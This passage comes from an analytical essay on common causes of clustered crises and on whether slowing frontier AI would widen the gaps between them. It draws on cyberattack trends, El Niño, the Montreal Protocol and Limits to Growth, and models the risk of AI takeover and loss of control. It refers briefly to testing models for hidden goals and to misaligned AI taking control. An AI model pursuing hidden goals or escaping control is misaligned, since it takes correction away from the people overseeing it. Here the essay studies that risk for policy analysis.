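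The two statements are compatible if cheap models lag behind frontier models. Suppose the lag is nine months. If frontier progress halved tomorrow, the cheap models attackers use would keep improving at the old pace for nine months. They might do so for longer if their developers used the time to catch up.

Some of the rise also comes from unfixed vulnerabilities rather than from how good the models are. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, who blamed vulnerabilities that organisations had "tolerated for far too long". AI made them easy to find. If more organisations had fixed them earlier, the same models would have done less damage.

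### Weaknesses in internet cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) does not name the algorithms or reveal the companies' methods. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cyber agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...*, December 2026).

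This challenge depends closely on the capability of the most advanced models. The companies had not released the models, so neither cheap copies nor widespread use can explain the discovery. The two companies also made their findings separately, which suggests that models this capable tend to find such weaknesses, though two cases cannot prove it. Slower progress at both companies would probably have delayed the discovery and left more time to replace the vulnerable algorithms.

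The weaknesses do not affect the American replacement standards, published from 2024 onwards, which are meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The challenge is urgent partly because many organisations have been slow to adopt the new standards.

If cheaper models reach the same level, criminals may find the weaknesses themselves, even if the two companies keep their methods secret. Organisations have until then to switch. Slowing frontier development now would give them more time only if it also slowed the developers who are catching up.

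### Thin papers and missing office jobs

On 1 October 2026, the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals have reviewed them, limited each submitter to two papers a month. It called the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), reports that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 and that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

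Writing a thin paper doesn't require a frontier model, and the growth began when models were much weaker. The main causes were probably cheap access, growing use and an academic career system that rewards publishing more. If frontier progress had slowed in 2025, researchers could have kept producing such papers with the models they already had. Better models may have added to the growth by making publishable results easier to get, but it is impossible to tell from the submission figures how much they added.

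The cap was a direct response that did not require anyone to slow AI. Submissions still rose another 4% in October, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026). The increase might have been larger without the cap.

The cause of the gap in American office hiring is much less certain. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026) describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and they name AI only as a possible cause.

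Their caution makes sense, because the decline began early. In April 2023 ChatGPT had been public for less than six months, and AI could not yet do most office work. American interest rates had risen steeply over the previous year, and many technology companies had overhired during the pandemic. The 1.5 million figure also assumes the old trend would otherwise have continued.

Whether slower progress in frontier AI would have helped depends on why employers held back from hiring junior staff. If they were already using AI for work that junior staff used to do, slower progress would have changed little in the short run. If they expected much better AI within a year or two and did not want to train people for jobs that might disappear, slower progress could have changed their plans. If borrowing had become too expensive, slower progress would have made no difference. Total employment figures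 cannot distinguish these explanations, but comparing similar employers that adopted AI at different times would help.

### What 272 experts could and could not judge

No survey has yet settled how many AI risks come from the same source. One of the most detailed, a 2026 study by Saeri and colleagues, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Over three rounds between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries considered 24 risks. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

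The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments took no extra measures. A catastrophe here means, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, a much lower threshold than Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's.

These ratings alone do not give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because that chance also depends on how the risks are related. For 18 risks with exactly a 10% chance each, it would be 85% if they were independent and 10% if they always occurred together. It could exceed 85% if some risks excluded each other. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined probability and warn that the outcomes are "likely correlated".

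The categories also overlap. An AI-designed bioweapon could count both as a weapon and as a dangerous capability. Competition between AI developers is listed as a separate risk, but it is better understood as a cause of several others. The experts may also be too pessimistic, since specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

The study is more informative about which risks might persist. In a second scenario, where organisations and governments took practical, cost-effective measures, the experts' estimate for catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, and for competition from about 17% to 7%. Their estimates for environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power all stayed above 10%. Saeri and colleagues argue that safeguards inside AI models cannot remove problems that arise from who owns AI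 and how markets work. This is weak evidence against a single driver, because the experts had to imagine the measures and the scenarios did not specify a slowdown.

### The frontier, diffusion and politics

AI takeover should follow the frontier most closely, because it requires systems that can outmanoeuvre people, and the first such systems will almost certainly be frontier models. Discovering unknown weaknesses in cryptography and inventing new kinds of weapon should also follow the frontier closely. The threshold model is a reasonable approximation for these challenges, though the relevant scale may be autonomy or skill in mathematics instead of general ability.

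Diffusion matters more for attacks on poorly protected computers, floods of low-quality text and most job losses. These harms need many users, low prices and time for organisations to change how they work. The frontier still limits what can spread, so slowing it would eventually affect these harms too. The delay could be months for hacking tools that criminals can download and years for office work. The danger from engineered pathogens depends on both the frontier and diffusion. A frontier model may be the first able to help design a pathogen, but the danger grows with the number of people who can use such a model.

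Political decisions determine much of the timing of preventive war, the rights of digital minds and the sharing of new wealth. A government might attack because it wrongly believes that a rival is close to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the mere impression that a rival could locate one's nuclear weapons might undermine deterrence. Faster AI progress makes such fears more likely, but so do secrecy and poor relations between countries. Rivalry may be an earlier common cause, since it both speeds up AI development and directly makes war more likely. Slowing AI without easing the rivalry would leave its direct effect on the risk of war in place.

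Concentrated power is the hardest risk to trace to a single driver. Frontier AI could give a small group the means to take control, but laws and institutions also affect who owns the AI and what they can do with it. Carlsmith thinks risks such as bioweapons and mass unemployment probably strengthen the case for restraining AI, but he is unsure whether restraint would make concentrated power more or less likely. An international agreement to slow AI could leave fewer people in control of the technology.

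## When a common cause can be acted on

A common cause gives people a single thing to act on, but acting on it may be impossible, too slow or too costly. It is a lever, meaning a point where an available action changes the outcome of many challenges together, if it meets three conditions:

- someone can change the cause;
- the change reaches the harms in time;
- the side effects are smaller than the gain.

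It also has to be a real cause, as the test by intervention requires. Changing something that merely accompanies the crises would achieve nothing.

### El Niño: a cause that nobody can change

El Niño is a warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every two to seven years, often followed by a cooling called La Niña. Both shift heat and rainfall across several continents, so they can damage harvests in distant countries in the same year. In *Synchronous crop failures and climate-forced production variability*, Anderson, Seager and colleagues (2019) estimated how much of the variation in harvests from 1980 to 2010 came from El Niño and three regional climate patterns.

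| Share of variation due to the four patterns | Within each region | In the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Maize | 23% | 18% |
| Wheat | 17% | 6% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 7% |

Gains in some regions largely offset losses in others for wheat and soybeans, but less so for maize because of where it grows. When an El Niño gives way to a La Niña, soybean losses and gains in the United States and southeastern South America roughly balance, since the two regions grew 32% and 46% of the world's crop in 2010. For maize, the shares were 31% and 8%, so changes in the South American harvest are too small to offset those in the United States.

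Only El Niño can make harvests fail around the world at once. The El Niño of 1983 was one of the three strongest in at least 150 years. Drought ruined maize in southern Africa, and a hot, dry summer then damaged the American crop. Together these losses made up the largest simultaneous crop failure since 1960. The American losses were not the size El Niño alone should have caused, so other factors probably contributed. One case cannot show how often El Niño causes such failures. In 2023 Anderson still considered El Niño's importance relative to random weather poorly understood, because most research relied on records of less than 50 years.

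Forecasters can predict an El Niño, although nobody can prevent one. *Two-thirds of global cropland area impacted by climate oscillations* gives a warning time of several months to a year for such patterns. Columbia University (2019) highlighted this use of seasonal forecasts when it announced the 2019 results. A single forecast covers harvests on several continents, whereas independent crop failures would each need a separate forecast. Governments can use the time to buy grain, and relief agencies can move food closer to the people who will need it.

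They also have to know which harvests fail together. A West African country that imports maize from southeastern Africa may find its supplier short of maize in the same year that its own harvest is poor, because El Niño tends to bring drought to both. Anderson and colleagues point out that trade can replace expensive grain reserves only if harvests fail independently. More people now depend on trade, and the share of the world's food that crossed a border rose from 15% to 23% between 1986 and 2009.

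### Greenhouse gases: a slow lever

People can reduce their greenhouse gas emissions, which drive many hazards at once. *Broad threat to humanity from cumulative climate hazards intensified by greenhouse gas emissions* (Mora et al., 2018) searched 3,280 papers for documented cases in which any of ten climate hazards had affected any of 89 aspects of human life. It found cases for 467 of the 890 possible combinations of hazard and aspect. Heatwaves, for example, had killed people, buckled railways and cut milk production.

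The researchers then added water scarcity to the list and estimated how each hazard would change by the end of the century. They rescaled each hazard so that 1 was the largest change projected for it under high emissions, then added up the scores for each place. With deep emission cuts, half the world's people would face a total of about 1. If emissions kept rising throughout the century, they would face about 3. On some tropical coasts, the total would reach 3 with deep cuts and 6 without.

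A score of 3 could mean three hazards at their largest projected change or six at half of it. The index measures change rather than damage, so a large increase in fires counts as much as a large rise in sea level. Many climate researchers now think the high-emission scenario is unlikely, so deep cuts would achieve less relative to the world's current path than these figures suggest. Even so, no measure aimed at floods or fires alone could reduce so many hazards together.

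Mora and colleagues found that the regions where different hazards would change most overlap little, because soil, terrain and land use alter the effects of warming and rain. A common driver can therefore cause a different set of crises in each country, and a country that studies only its own floods may underestimate the driver's effects elsewhere.

Emission cuts take a long time to work. Much of the carbon dioxide already in the air will stay there for centuries, so lower emissions only slow the build-up. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimated that global temperature trends under low and high emissions would begin to differ noticeably within about 20 years. Sea levels will keep rising for centuries either way. Methane breaks down in roughly a decade, so cutting it brings faster results. Emission cuts can therefore reduce the heatwaves of the 2050s but come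 too late for a town that the sea will flood in 2040.

Control is also spread among billions of people and nearly 200 governments. Cauthen recounts the ecologist Garrett Hardin's explanation of why this matters in *Christian Biopolitics*. A herdsman who adds a cow to a shared pasture gets the whole benefit, while everyone who uses the pasture shares the damage. Pollution works the same way, since whoever cleans up pays the full cost but receives a small part of the benefit. Hardin proposed "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon" as a remedy.

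### The Montreal Protocol

The treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals came close to Hardin's remedy. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1985 British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, so they were a common cause of ozone loss and some global warming.

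In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve CFC production by 1998. They soon strengthened the treaty to require a complete phase-out, and every country eventually joined. According to the 2022 assessment by the World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme, the treaty had eliminated nearly 99% of the production and use of the chemicals it controlled. Ozone in the upper stratosphere had been increasing by about 1% to 2% a decade since 2000. The assessment expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. Recovery is slow because some CFCs stay in the air for a century.

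The effect on the climate can only be estimated, because nobody can observe a world in which CFC use kept growing. Velders and colleagues calculated in 2007 that by 2010 the controls on these chemicals would be preventing five to six times as much warming pollution each year as the first targets of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty.

Replacing CFCs had only small side effects because other chemicals could also keep food cold and make spray cans work. DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could develop alternatives within about five years if regulation created a market for them. A few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments had few producers to regulate, and those companies could profit from selling the replacements. The treaty restricted trade with countries that didn't join, which removed much of the advantage of staying out. A fund helped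 poorer countries pay for the change.

Few other common causes have all these advantages. Fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy, and thousands of companies and many national governments earn money from them. A fossil fuel treaty modelled on the Montreal Protocol would require countries to replace far more equipment and overcome far more opposition.

The first substitutes also created a new problem. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) do not deplete ozone, but they warm the climate, and their use grew quickly. In 2016 governments amended the treaty to cover them, which should avoid roughly 0.3°C to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

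### Economic growth as the driver

In the late 1960s some scientists began to look for a common cause of pollution, hunger and the arms race. In 1969 the biophysicist John Platt, in *What We Must Do*, called on scientists to mobilise against these crises as they had in wartime. He expected nuclear war, famine, ecological damage, failed development, local wars and the gap between rich and poor to threaten the world within five to twenty years. Cauthen quotes his warning that the "strains and crises of the next decade may kill us all".

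Platt believed the crises were part of one rapid transformation. In an interview in Oltmans's *On Growth* (1974), he compared it to more than ten industrial revolutions and Protestant reformations packed into twenty years.

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues, turned a similar idea into a computer model linking population, food production, industry, pollution and the use of non-renewable resources. The first run assumed that existing trends would continue. Most of the later runs, which an essay on the website Resilience lists in order, added another technical remedy.

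| Remedies in the model | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| None (the "standard run") | Resources run short |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Nuclear power and recycling, for "unlimited" resources | Pollution |
| The same, with pollution controls | Too little farmland |
| The same, with higher crop yields | Pollution again |
| "Unlimited" resources, pollution controls and "perfect" birth control | A food shortage, delayed by a decade or two |
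| All of these remedies together | Eroded land, scarce resources and pollution at once |

Each remedy allows growth to continue until it meets another limit. In the last row, three crises arrive together because the remedies postponed them all while population and industry kept growing. Solving problems separately can therefore make crises coincide if the driver continues.

The arithmetic of growth explains why larger supplies help so little. If known reserves would last s years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate r, they will last

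ln(1 + r × s) / r years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. In 1972 the known reserves of chromium would have lasted 420 years at a constant rate of use. With use growing by 2.6% a year, they would last 95 years, and five times the reserves would last only 154. Halving the growth rate would stretch the original reserves to about 144 years, nearly as much as finding four times as much chromium again.

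*The Limits to Growth* reports that when population was held constant after 1975 in its model, industry still grew exponentially until it ran out of resources and collapsed. The model was stable only when population and industrial capital both stopped growing and the technical remedies were also in place. These policies also had to start early enough. When they began in 2000 instead of 1975, the stability did not last, because population and industry had already grown too large.

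### Prices and innovation

Many economists thought the modellers had built the crises into the model. Allen Kneese and Ronald Ridker told the US Congress in 1973 that population, capital and pollution could grow exponentially in every run, while the technologies for coping with them improved only in occasional steps, if at all. Researchers at the University of Sussex found that the results depended heavily on a few assumptions, which they considered too pessimistic. The modellers replied that the Sussex group had not offered an alternative model of how growth and resources interact.

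The model also had no markets to make a scarce resource more expensive. The economist Julian Simon argued that a shortage of copper would raise its price, which would lead people to find more, use less and develop substitutes. In 1980 he bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would be cheaper by 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and he won. Simon might have lost a bet covering a different decade, but nothing like the feared exhaustion of metals has happened.

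Prices deal with scarce metals better than with pollution. A mine owner profits from a shortage and so has a reason to save copper for later. Nobody owns the atmosphere, and a factory that pollutes it pays nothing unless a government makes it pay. Kneese and Ridker themselves conceded that carbon dioxide emissions might set a fairly firm long-term limit. The critics therefore had a strong case that resource shortages do not need a common remedy, but a weaker one about the climate.

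Later comparisons with data have revived interest in the book. In 2008 the physicist Graham Turner found that the world had closely followed the standard run from 1970 to 2000. In 2020 Gaya Herrington found that more recent data also broadly fitted the model. In one of the two scenarios that fitted best, growth peaks and a steep decline follows by about 2040. The other assumes much better technology and ends in a milder decline. A 2023 recalibration of the model again produced a collapse, but the peaks were higher and came a few years later than before.

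These comparisons are a weaker test of the model than they seem. Before the peak, the model's runs mostly show population, output and pollution rising, and so do forecasts without a collapse. A close fit up to 2020 is evidence that the world kept growing, which the critics never denied. The dispute is about what happens after the peak, which the data cannot yet settle.

Even if the model is right, economic growth would be a poor driver to act on. No government controls the world's growth, and few could win an election by promising to stop it. The economist Henry Wallich objected that halting growth too early would keep billions of people poor and that the technology needed to solve the problems depended on further growth. The harm would begin at once, while the benefit would be uncertain and decades away. *The Limits to Growth*, by Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, was more hopeful. The Club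 of Rome, which commissioned the book, quotes it as describing the problem of delayed decisions as "easily solvable" if society chose to act.

### How far back to act

Economic growth helped cause ozone depletion, since richer people bought more refrigerators. Governments protected the ozone layer without slowing growth by acting on a narrower cause, CFCs, for which substitutes existed. Causes further back tend to affect more crises, but more other things also depend on them. Stopping growth might have reduced ozone loss, warming and resource use together, at an enormous cost. Banning CFCs helped only with ozone loss and warming, but it cost comparatively little.

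A text in the magazine Radical Software shows how someone might choose among several root causes. It traces every current threat to human survival to technological progress, population growth and mistaken Western values. Because it treats each as necessary for disaster, it concludes that correcting any one would prevent it, and it argues that attitudes to the environment are the only practical place to start.

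Removing a necessary cause prevents the harm, just as a fire goes out without fuel, heat or air. It is harder to believe that population growth is a necessary cause, because two countries could fight a nuclear war without it. Removing a cause that only makes harm more likely lowers the risk but doesn't end it.

A common cause can be acted on even if it is not the only cause of any crisis. In *Global collaboration of scientists needed to solve polycrisis, say researchers* (2024), Michael Lawrence explains that entangled crises "lack single causes and thus have no simple solutions". The same announcement recommends looking for points where one measure would ease several crises. For example, limiting global warming to 2°C could reduce extreme weather, damage to ecosystems, illness and migration. Warming is one of several causes of each.

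### A lever for crises that coincide by chance

Crises that coincide by chance have no common cause to act on to prevent them. But the same government has to respond to all of them, so strengthening its response capacity can help with each.

Better forecasting and faster decisions, like reserve funds, help with many kinds of crisis. By Little's law, halving the time needed to handle a challenge halves the average number open at once, just as halving the rate at which challenges arrive would.

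Platt traced the crises to a common transformation, but he chose this kind of lever instead of proposing to slow technology. He wanted research centres on the scale of Los Alamos, where American scientists developed the atomic bomb, to work on problems such as keeping the peace, feeding people and measuring social harm. They would produce "social inventions", his term for new methods and institutions such as opinion polls, the Peace Corps and the "hot line" between Washington and Moscow. Some of their plans might be unpopular at first, but they would be ready when a crisis made people willing to try them.

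Platt thought such inventions could spread quickly. He had studied some 40 major achievements in social science with the political scientist Karl Deutsch, and reported that more than half of the major social innovations since 1940 had been adopted or had wide effects in under 12 years. This record is biased towards success because it leaves out inventions that never caught on. Twelve years is also far too long if challenges arrive every six months. Governments never mobilised scientists on the scale Platt wanted, so humanity's survival of the crises he feared in the 1970s is not evidence for his remedy.

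Several proposals in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* would also increase response capacity. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to build and test AI tools for finding out what is true, making deals and advising decision-makers, so that the tools are widely used before an intelligence explosion is under way. They also want officials to learn about the likely challenges now, which would save time when they have to make decisions. A government with such tools and better-informed officials would also cope better with a drought or a bank failure.

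The other proposals are more specific. Designing laws for digital minds in advance would not help much with a pandemic, and neither would spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, which is meant to prevent one group from gaining too much power.

The capacity to respond to crises can also fail from a common cause. If every ministry takes advice from the same AI model, one flaw in the model could mislead them all at once, much as the tsunami at Fukushima disabled both the generators and the batteries. Using several independently built systems would reduce this danger, as would keeping some officials who can work without AI.

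### More capacity or a slower driver

In the ten-challenge example, the society again faces one crisis a year on average, either from independent challenges or from a driver that runs fast in one year out of five. This table gives the average number of crises per century that it cannot handle.

| | Independent challenges | Common driver |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity for two crises a year | 8.5 | 45 |
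| Capacity for three | 1.5 | 28 |
| Capacity for four | 0.2 | 14 |
| Capacity for two, half as many fast years | – | 22 |
| Capacity for three, half as many fast years | – | 14 |

Adding capacity for one more crisis prevents over 80% of the failures when crises are independent, but only about 40% when they share a driver, because a fast year often brings four or five crises at once. Halving the number of fast years prevents slightly more failures than that. It also reduces the total number of crises from 100 a century to 60, while extra capacity leaves the total unchanged. The total matters because even a crisis that a government handles well can kill people and cost money.

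The case for slowing the driver rather than adding capacity is weaker if the attempt to slow it may fail. If the attempt had an even chance of halving the number of fast years, the society would expect about 34 unhandled crises a century, compared with 28 if it reliably added capacity to handle a third crisis. The result could change if the extra capacity were expensive or did not exist in practice.

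An accelerating driver is harder to match. In the five-threshold example, the last two challenges arrive about three weeks apart. A government would need to handle each in three weeks instead of 18 months to have only one open at a time. AI tools are unlikely to shorten elections and negotiations that much. *Beyond the Limits*, the 1992 sequel to *The Limits to Growth*, describes a similar danger, in which problems worsen until they overwhelm people's ingenuity and attention and the society collapses.

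Response capacity is easier to control than most drivers. A government can train staff, fill grain stores and test emergency plans without asking its rivals to do the same, while slowing AI would probably require several governments and companies to cooperate. Governments have to start building this capacity early, though, because an inexperienced agency is of little use in its first crisis.

The side effects depend on the kind of capacity. Grain stores cost money in years without a crisis but put nobody at risk. Emergency powers let leaders act quickly but also make it easier for them to rule without courts or parliaments. For a society worried that AI will concentrate power, faster decisions by a small group could add to the danger. Training more people to make these decisions, or giving a parliament its own technical advisers, would be slower but safer.

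Governments often have to choose a response before they know why crises are clustering. If they slow something that turns out not to be the cause, they accept the drawbacks of slowing it and the crises continue. Extra response capacity is useful whether or not the crises share a cause, so it is the safer choice when the evidence for a common cause is weak. Relying on capacity alone becomes riskier than acting on the driver when that evidence is strong and the driver is accelerating.

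## What slowing AI would do to each challenge

The case for slowing AI rests on five premises:

1. Many of the challenges share a driver, AI capability.
2. Slower capability gains widen the spacing between challenges.
3. People use the extra time to prepare.
4. No other harm grows by more than the slowdown saves.
5. Someone can bring the slowdown about and keep it going.

The risks of AI takeover and new weapons closely track advances in frontier AI, while job losses depend more on how widely AI is adopted, so the challenges only partly share a driver. In the threshold model, slower advances put more time between the challenges, though some rules do this much better than others. Rivals and enforcement determine whether anyone can achieve a slowdown. The rest of the case for slowing AI depends on how people use the extra time and what else happens during it.

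### State risk and step risk

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk, which builds up with the time spent in a dangerous condition, from step risk, which comes with each advance, however fast people make it. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) notes that Toby Ord calls step risk "transition risk".

Someone crossing a battlefield faces state risk from a sniper and step risk from landmines. Running gives the sniper less time to aim but doesn't remove any mines from the path. Walking slowly helps only if the walker uses the time to look for mines.

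Suppose AI passes through five levels of capability. Each advance adds 0.04 to the total hazard, H (step risk), and each year spent at any level adds 0.02 (state risk). The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At one level a year, H is 5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.30, which gives a 26% chance. At half that pace, the same advances take ten years. This adds five years of state risk and leaves the step risk unchanged, so H rises to 0.40 and the chance of catastrophe to 33%.

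The result can change if researchers use each year to make all later years and advances safer.

| Share of later danger that a year of research removes | Chance of catastrophe at full speed | At half speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 33% |
| 10% | 22% | 23% |
| 20% | 18% | 17% |
| 30% | 15% | 13% |

The two speeds do equally well when the rate of learning is about 15%. If later levels are more dangerous than early ones, slowing down becomes worthwhile at a lower rate, because early research can then reduce more danger.

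### What people could do with the time

*Against racing to AGI* gives an example of how time helps safety research. If a race doubles the pace of AI development, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next replaces it. Over four generations, they get 24 months of work if a new model arrives every six months, compared with 48 if one arrives every year. They therefore know less by the time AI reaches any given level of capability.

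Supporters of racing reply that alignment research needs better models, both to study and to use as research assistants, so slower AI means slower alignment research. This is a good argument against stopping for decades with weak models, but a weaker one against spending longer with each model before building the next, provided researchers still have something to learn from the current one.

Researchers may quickly learn most of what they can from a new AI model. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects a burst of safety progress in the first weeks or months after AGI becomes available, because researchers can then test the real system. Fast progress might continue for about a year and then slow. If earlier models follow the same pattern, doubling the time researchers have with each one would less than double what they learn.

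Extra time is also more useful to a developer that can stop. Many safety researchers test models for dangerous abilities or hidden goals, but a bad result does little good if the company will release the model anyway.

The case for slowing AI to gain time is stronger for lawmaking and diplomacy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better machine learning cannot by itself produce an agreement between China and the United States that removes the motive for a preventive war. It also cannot stop competition from pushing people to hand decisions to AI. Legislatures need time to debate, and a race encourages companies to withhold information that voters need.

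People can still waste the extra time, as many organisations did when they put off adopting quantum-resistant cryptography. A slowdown might also make preparation seem less urgent. Developers could respond to gains in safety by taking bigger risks. Binder warns that selfish actors may accept gambles that are bad for humanity, so spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the total risk.

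### What safety research would have to achieve

The most detailed attempt to put numbers on this is the model by Gan, whose equations for the pace of AI progress also gave the arrival dates in the earlier threshold example. In the model, a company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The monthly hazard of losing control of AI is

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × pace) × e^(−S)

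where S is the stock of safety knowledge. State hazard is the monthly danger of having a model of a given capability, and step hazard is the danger per unit of capability gained. Each addition of about 0.69 to S halves the total.

At full speed, AI takes 18 months to outperform top human experts, and the chance of catastrophe over that period is 75%. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months.

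A regulator has to commit to a risk ceiling and a development deadline without knowing how productive safety research will be. The ceiling keeps the combined hazard from all frontier companies below about 0.049 a month, or roughly 1.6% for each of three companies. Under the deadline, no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, since a rival might otherwise take the lead.

Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final model would carry a hazard 57 times the ceiling, so safety research must halve the hazard almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, this takes at least 17 months even if all computing power goes to it, and the deadline allows 30 months in total. If research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no rule can both meet the deadline and keep the hazard within the ceiling.

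Under one rule that can keep them, the company first spends a year using all its computing power for safety research. It then repeats its original path of development, which by that time needs only an eighth of its computing power, and uses the rest for safety research. This works if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At exactly 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. The 75% figure is based on the full assumed productivity, so the comparison slightly understates the benefit.

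Customers would get no service for two and a half years and so lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. If research is as productive as assumed, a version with seven and a half months of learning also leaves an 8% risk, but customers lose only about 4% of the value.

These numbers are judgments, mostly from the AI Futures Project. Gan notes that one group of forecasters puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. If the danger at full speed is only 10%, slowing AI could reduce it by much less than these numbers suggest.

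The figure for safety research is also a judgment about delay. The AI Futures Project thought that a system of outside safety assessments could cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan treated this as the effect of a one-year pause and calculated that each month of research must remove 8.3% of all later danger, or 64% over a year. Because Gan built the usefulness of time into the model as an assumption, its results cannot be evidence that time is useful.

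The 8% also covers only loss of control. The model leaves out engineered pathogens, coups and mass unemployment, and a rule that works best against one danger may work poorly against the others.

### When slowing down raises the risk

Gan also calculates that if safety research achieves nothing, limiting capability research to 7.7% of computing power raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and making the company use older AI for its research raises it by 16.8 points. The second increase is larger because that rule adds time mostly at the end, when the models are most dangerous.

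In the threshold example, the rule about older AI kept the last challenges apart better than the other rules compared. A regulator worried about overloaded governments might therefore choose it, even though it is the rule to trust least if the concern is losing control.

A year-long pause at the start has the opposite effects. If the company then returns to full effort, the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if nobody learns anything. The company has more computing power after the pause, so it gets through the dangerous levels faster. But this catching up also narrows the gaps between challenges, so governments would face all five at once for longer.

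Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make a broader case for speed. If the world already has technologies that could destroy it, faster progress in every sector shortens the time people spend at each dangerous level of technology. It also makes them richer, and richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. Risk might then rise at first and fall later, in a "Kuznets curve", and growth would bring the safer period forward. In a later version with the same title, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

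According to a summary of his *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the model ties danger to consumption, when new technology is probably the main source. If he is right, the model gives little reason to expect the danger to fall as people get richer.

In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain that bringing risky experiments forward does not change their total risk. But if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments, faster growth makes the transition more dangerous.

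Limited response capacity could make faster progress more dangerous. Suppose society must make ten advances, each with a 1% risk, and faces a further 0.5% risk every year until it has made them. Going from one advance a year to two lowers the total risk from 14% to 12%. But if regulators are too busy at two a year to check each advance properly, and the risk of each rises to 3%, the total rises to 28%.

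Their argument is also about progress in general. A society that slowed only AI could keep improving its vaccines and getting richer, although more slowly if AI was doing much of that work.

### A speed limit that follows the evidence

Gan's regulator commits to a rule before learning how well safety research works. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator that learns along the way. People can learn about a technology by expanding it and seeing what happens, or by waiting for the side effects that take time to appear. Expanding is risky if nobody can reverse it, and waiting delays the benefits.

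In their model, the company knows at least as much as the regulator but cares less about harm to others, or gains more than its share if all goes well. The regulator caps how far the technology can expand in each period and revises the cap as evidence arrives. Below the cap, the company can do as it likes without penalty.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. Society does at least as well as if the regulator had steered the technology itself using its own information, whatever the company knows and however much risk it wants to take. If a company that is keener on risk than society still goes slower than the limit, it probably has a good reason, and society benefits from its caution. The adaptive limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator never has reason to abandon later.

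The result also holds if people can use the time to reduce the harm as well as learn about it. But the proof does not establish where a regulator should set the first limit, and the regulator must still be able to measure and enforce it.

The approach does not always favour slowing down. In hindsight, Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because continued development taught people a lot without causing significant harm. They wrote this in June 2026, before that autumn's rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks. An adaptive limit could have stayed loose in 2023 and tightened since.

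### How long a delay is worth

Bostrom argues for short delays, based on the interests of people alive today. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. If people have 40 years left on average, and medicine developed by superintelligence would give them 1,400, then launching superintelligence immediately raises their life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 97%.

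Few people would accept such odds. Bostrom's further models allow for waiting while safety improves, and in these the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is longest when the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly but steadily. A short wait is enough if safety improves quickly, and there is little reason to wait if it barely improves, unless the risk is so high that launching never makes sense.

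In many of his scenarios, people should move quickly to AGI and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". That would suit a world where the main danger comes from launching AGI. But cyberattacks, new pathogens and job losses may arrive before AGI does, and hurrying would leave less time between them.

By contrast, Gan finds that under the standard assumptions, a year of safety research achieves most at the very beginning. Waiting until month nine is better only if later models make safety research about three times as productive and half of what researchers learn early becomes obsolete.

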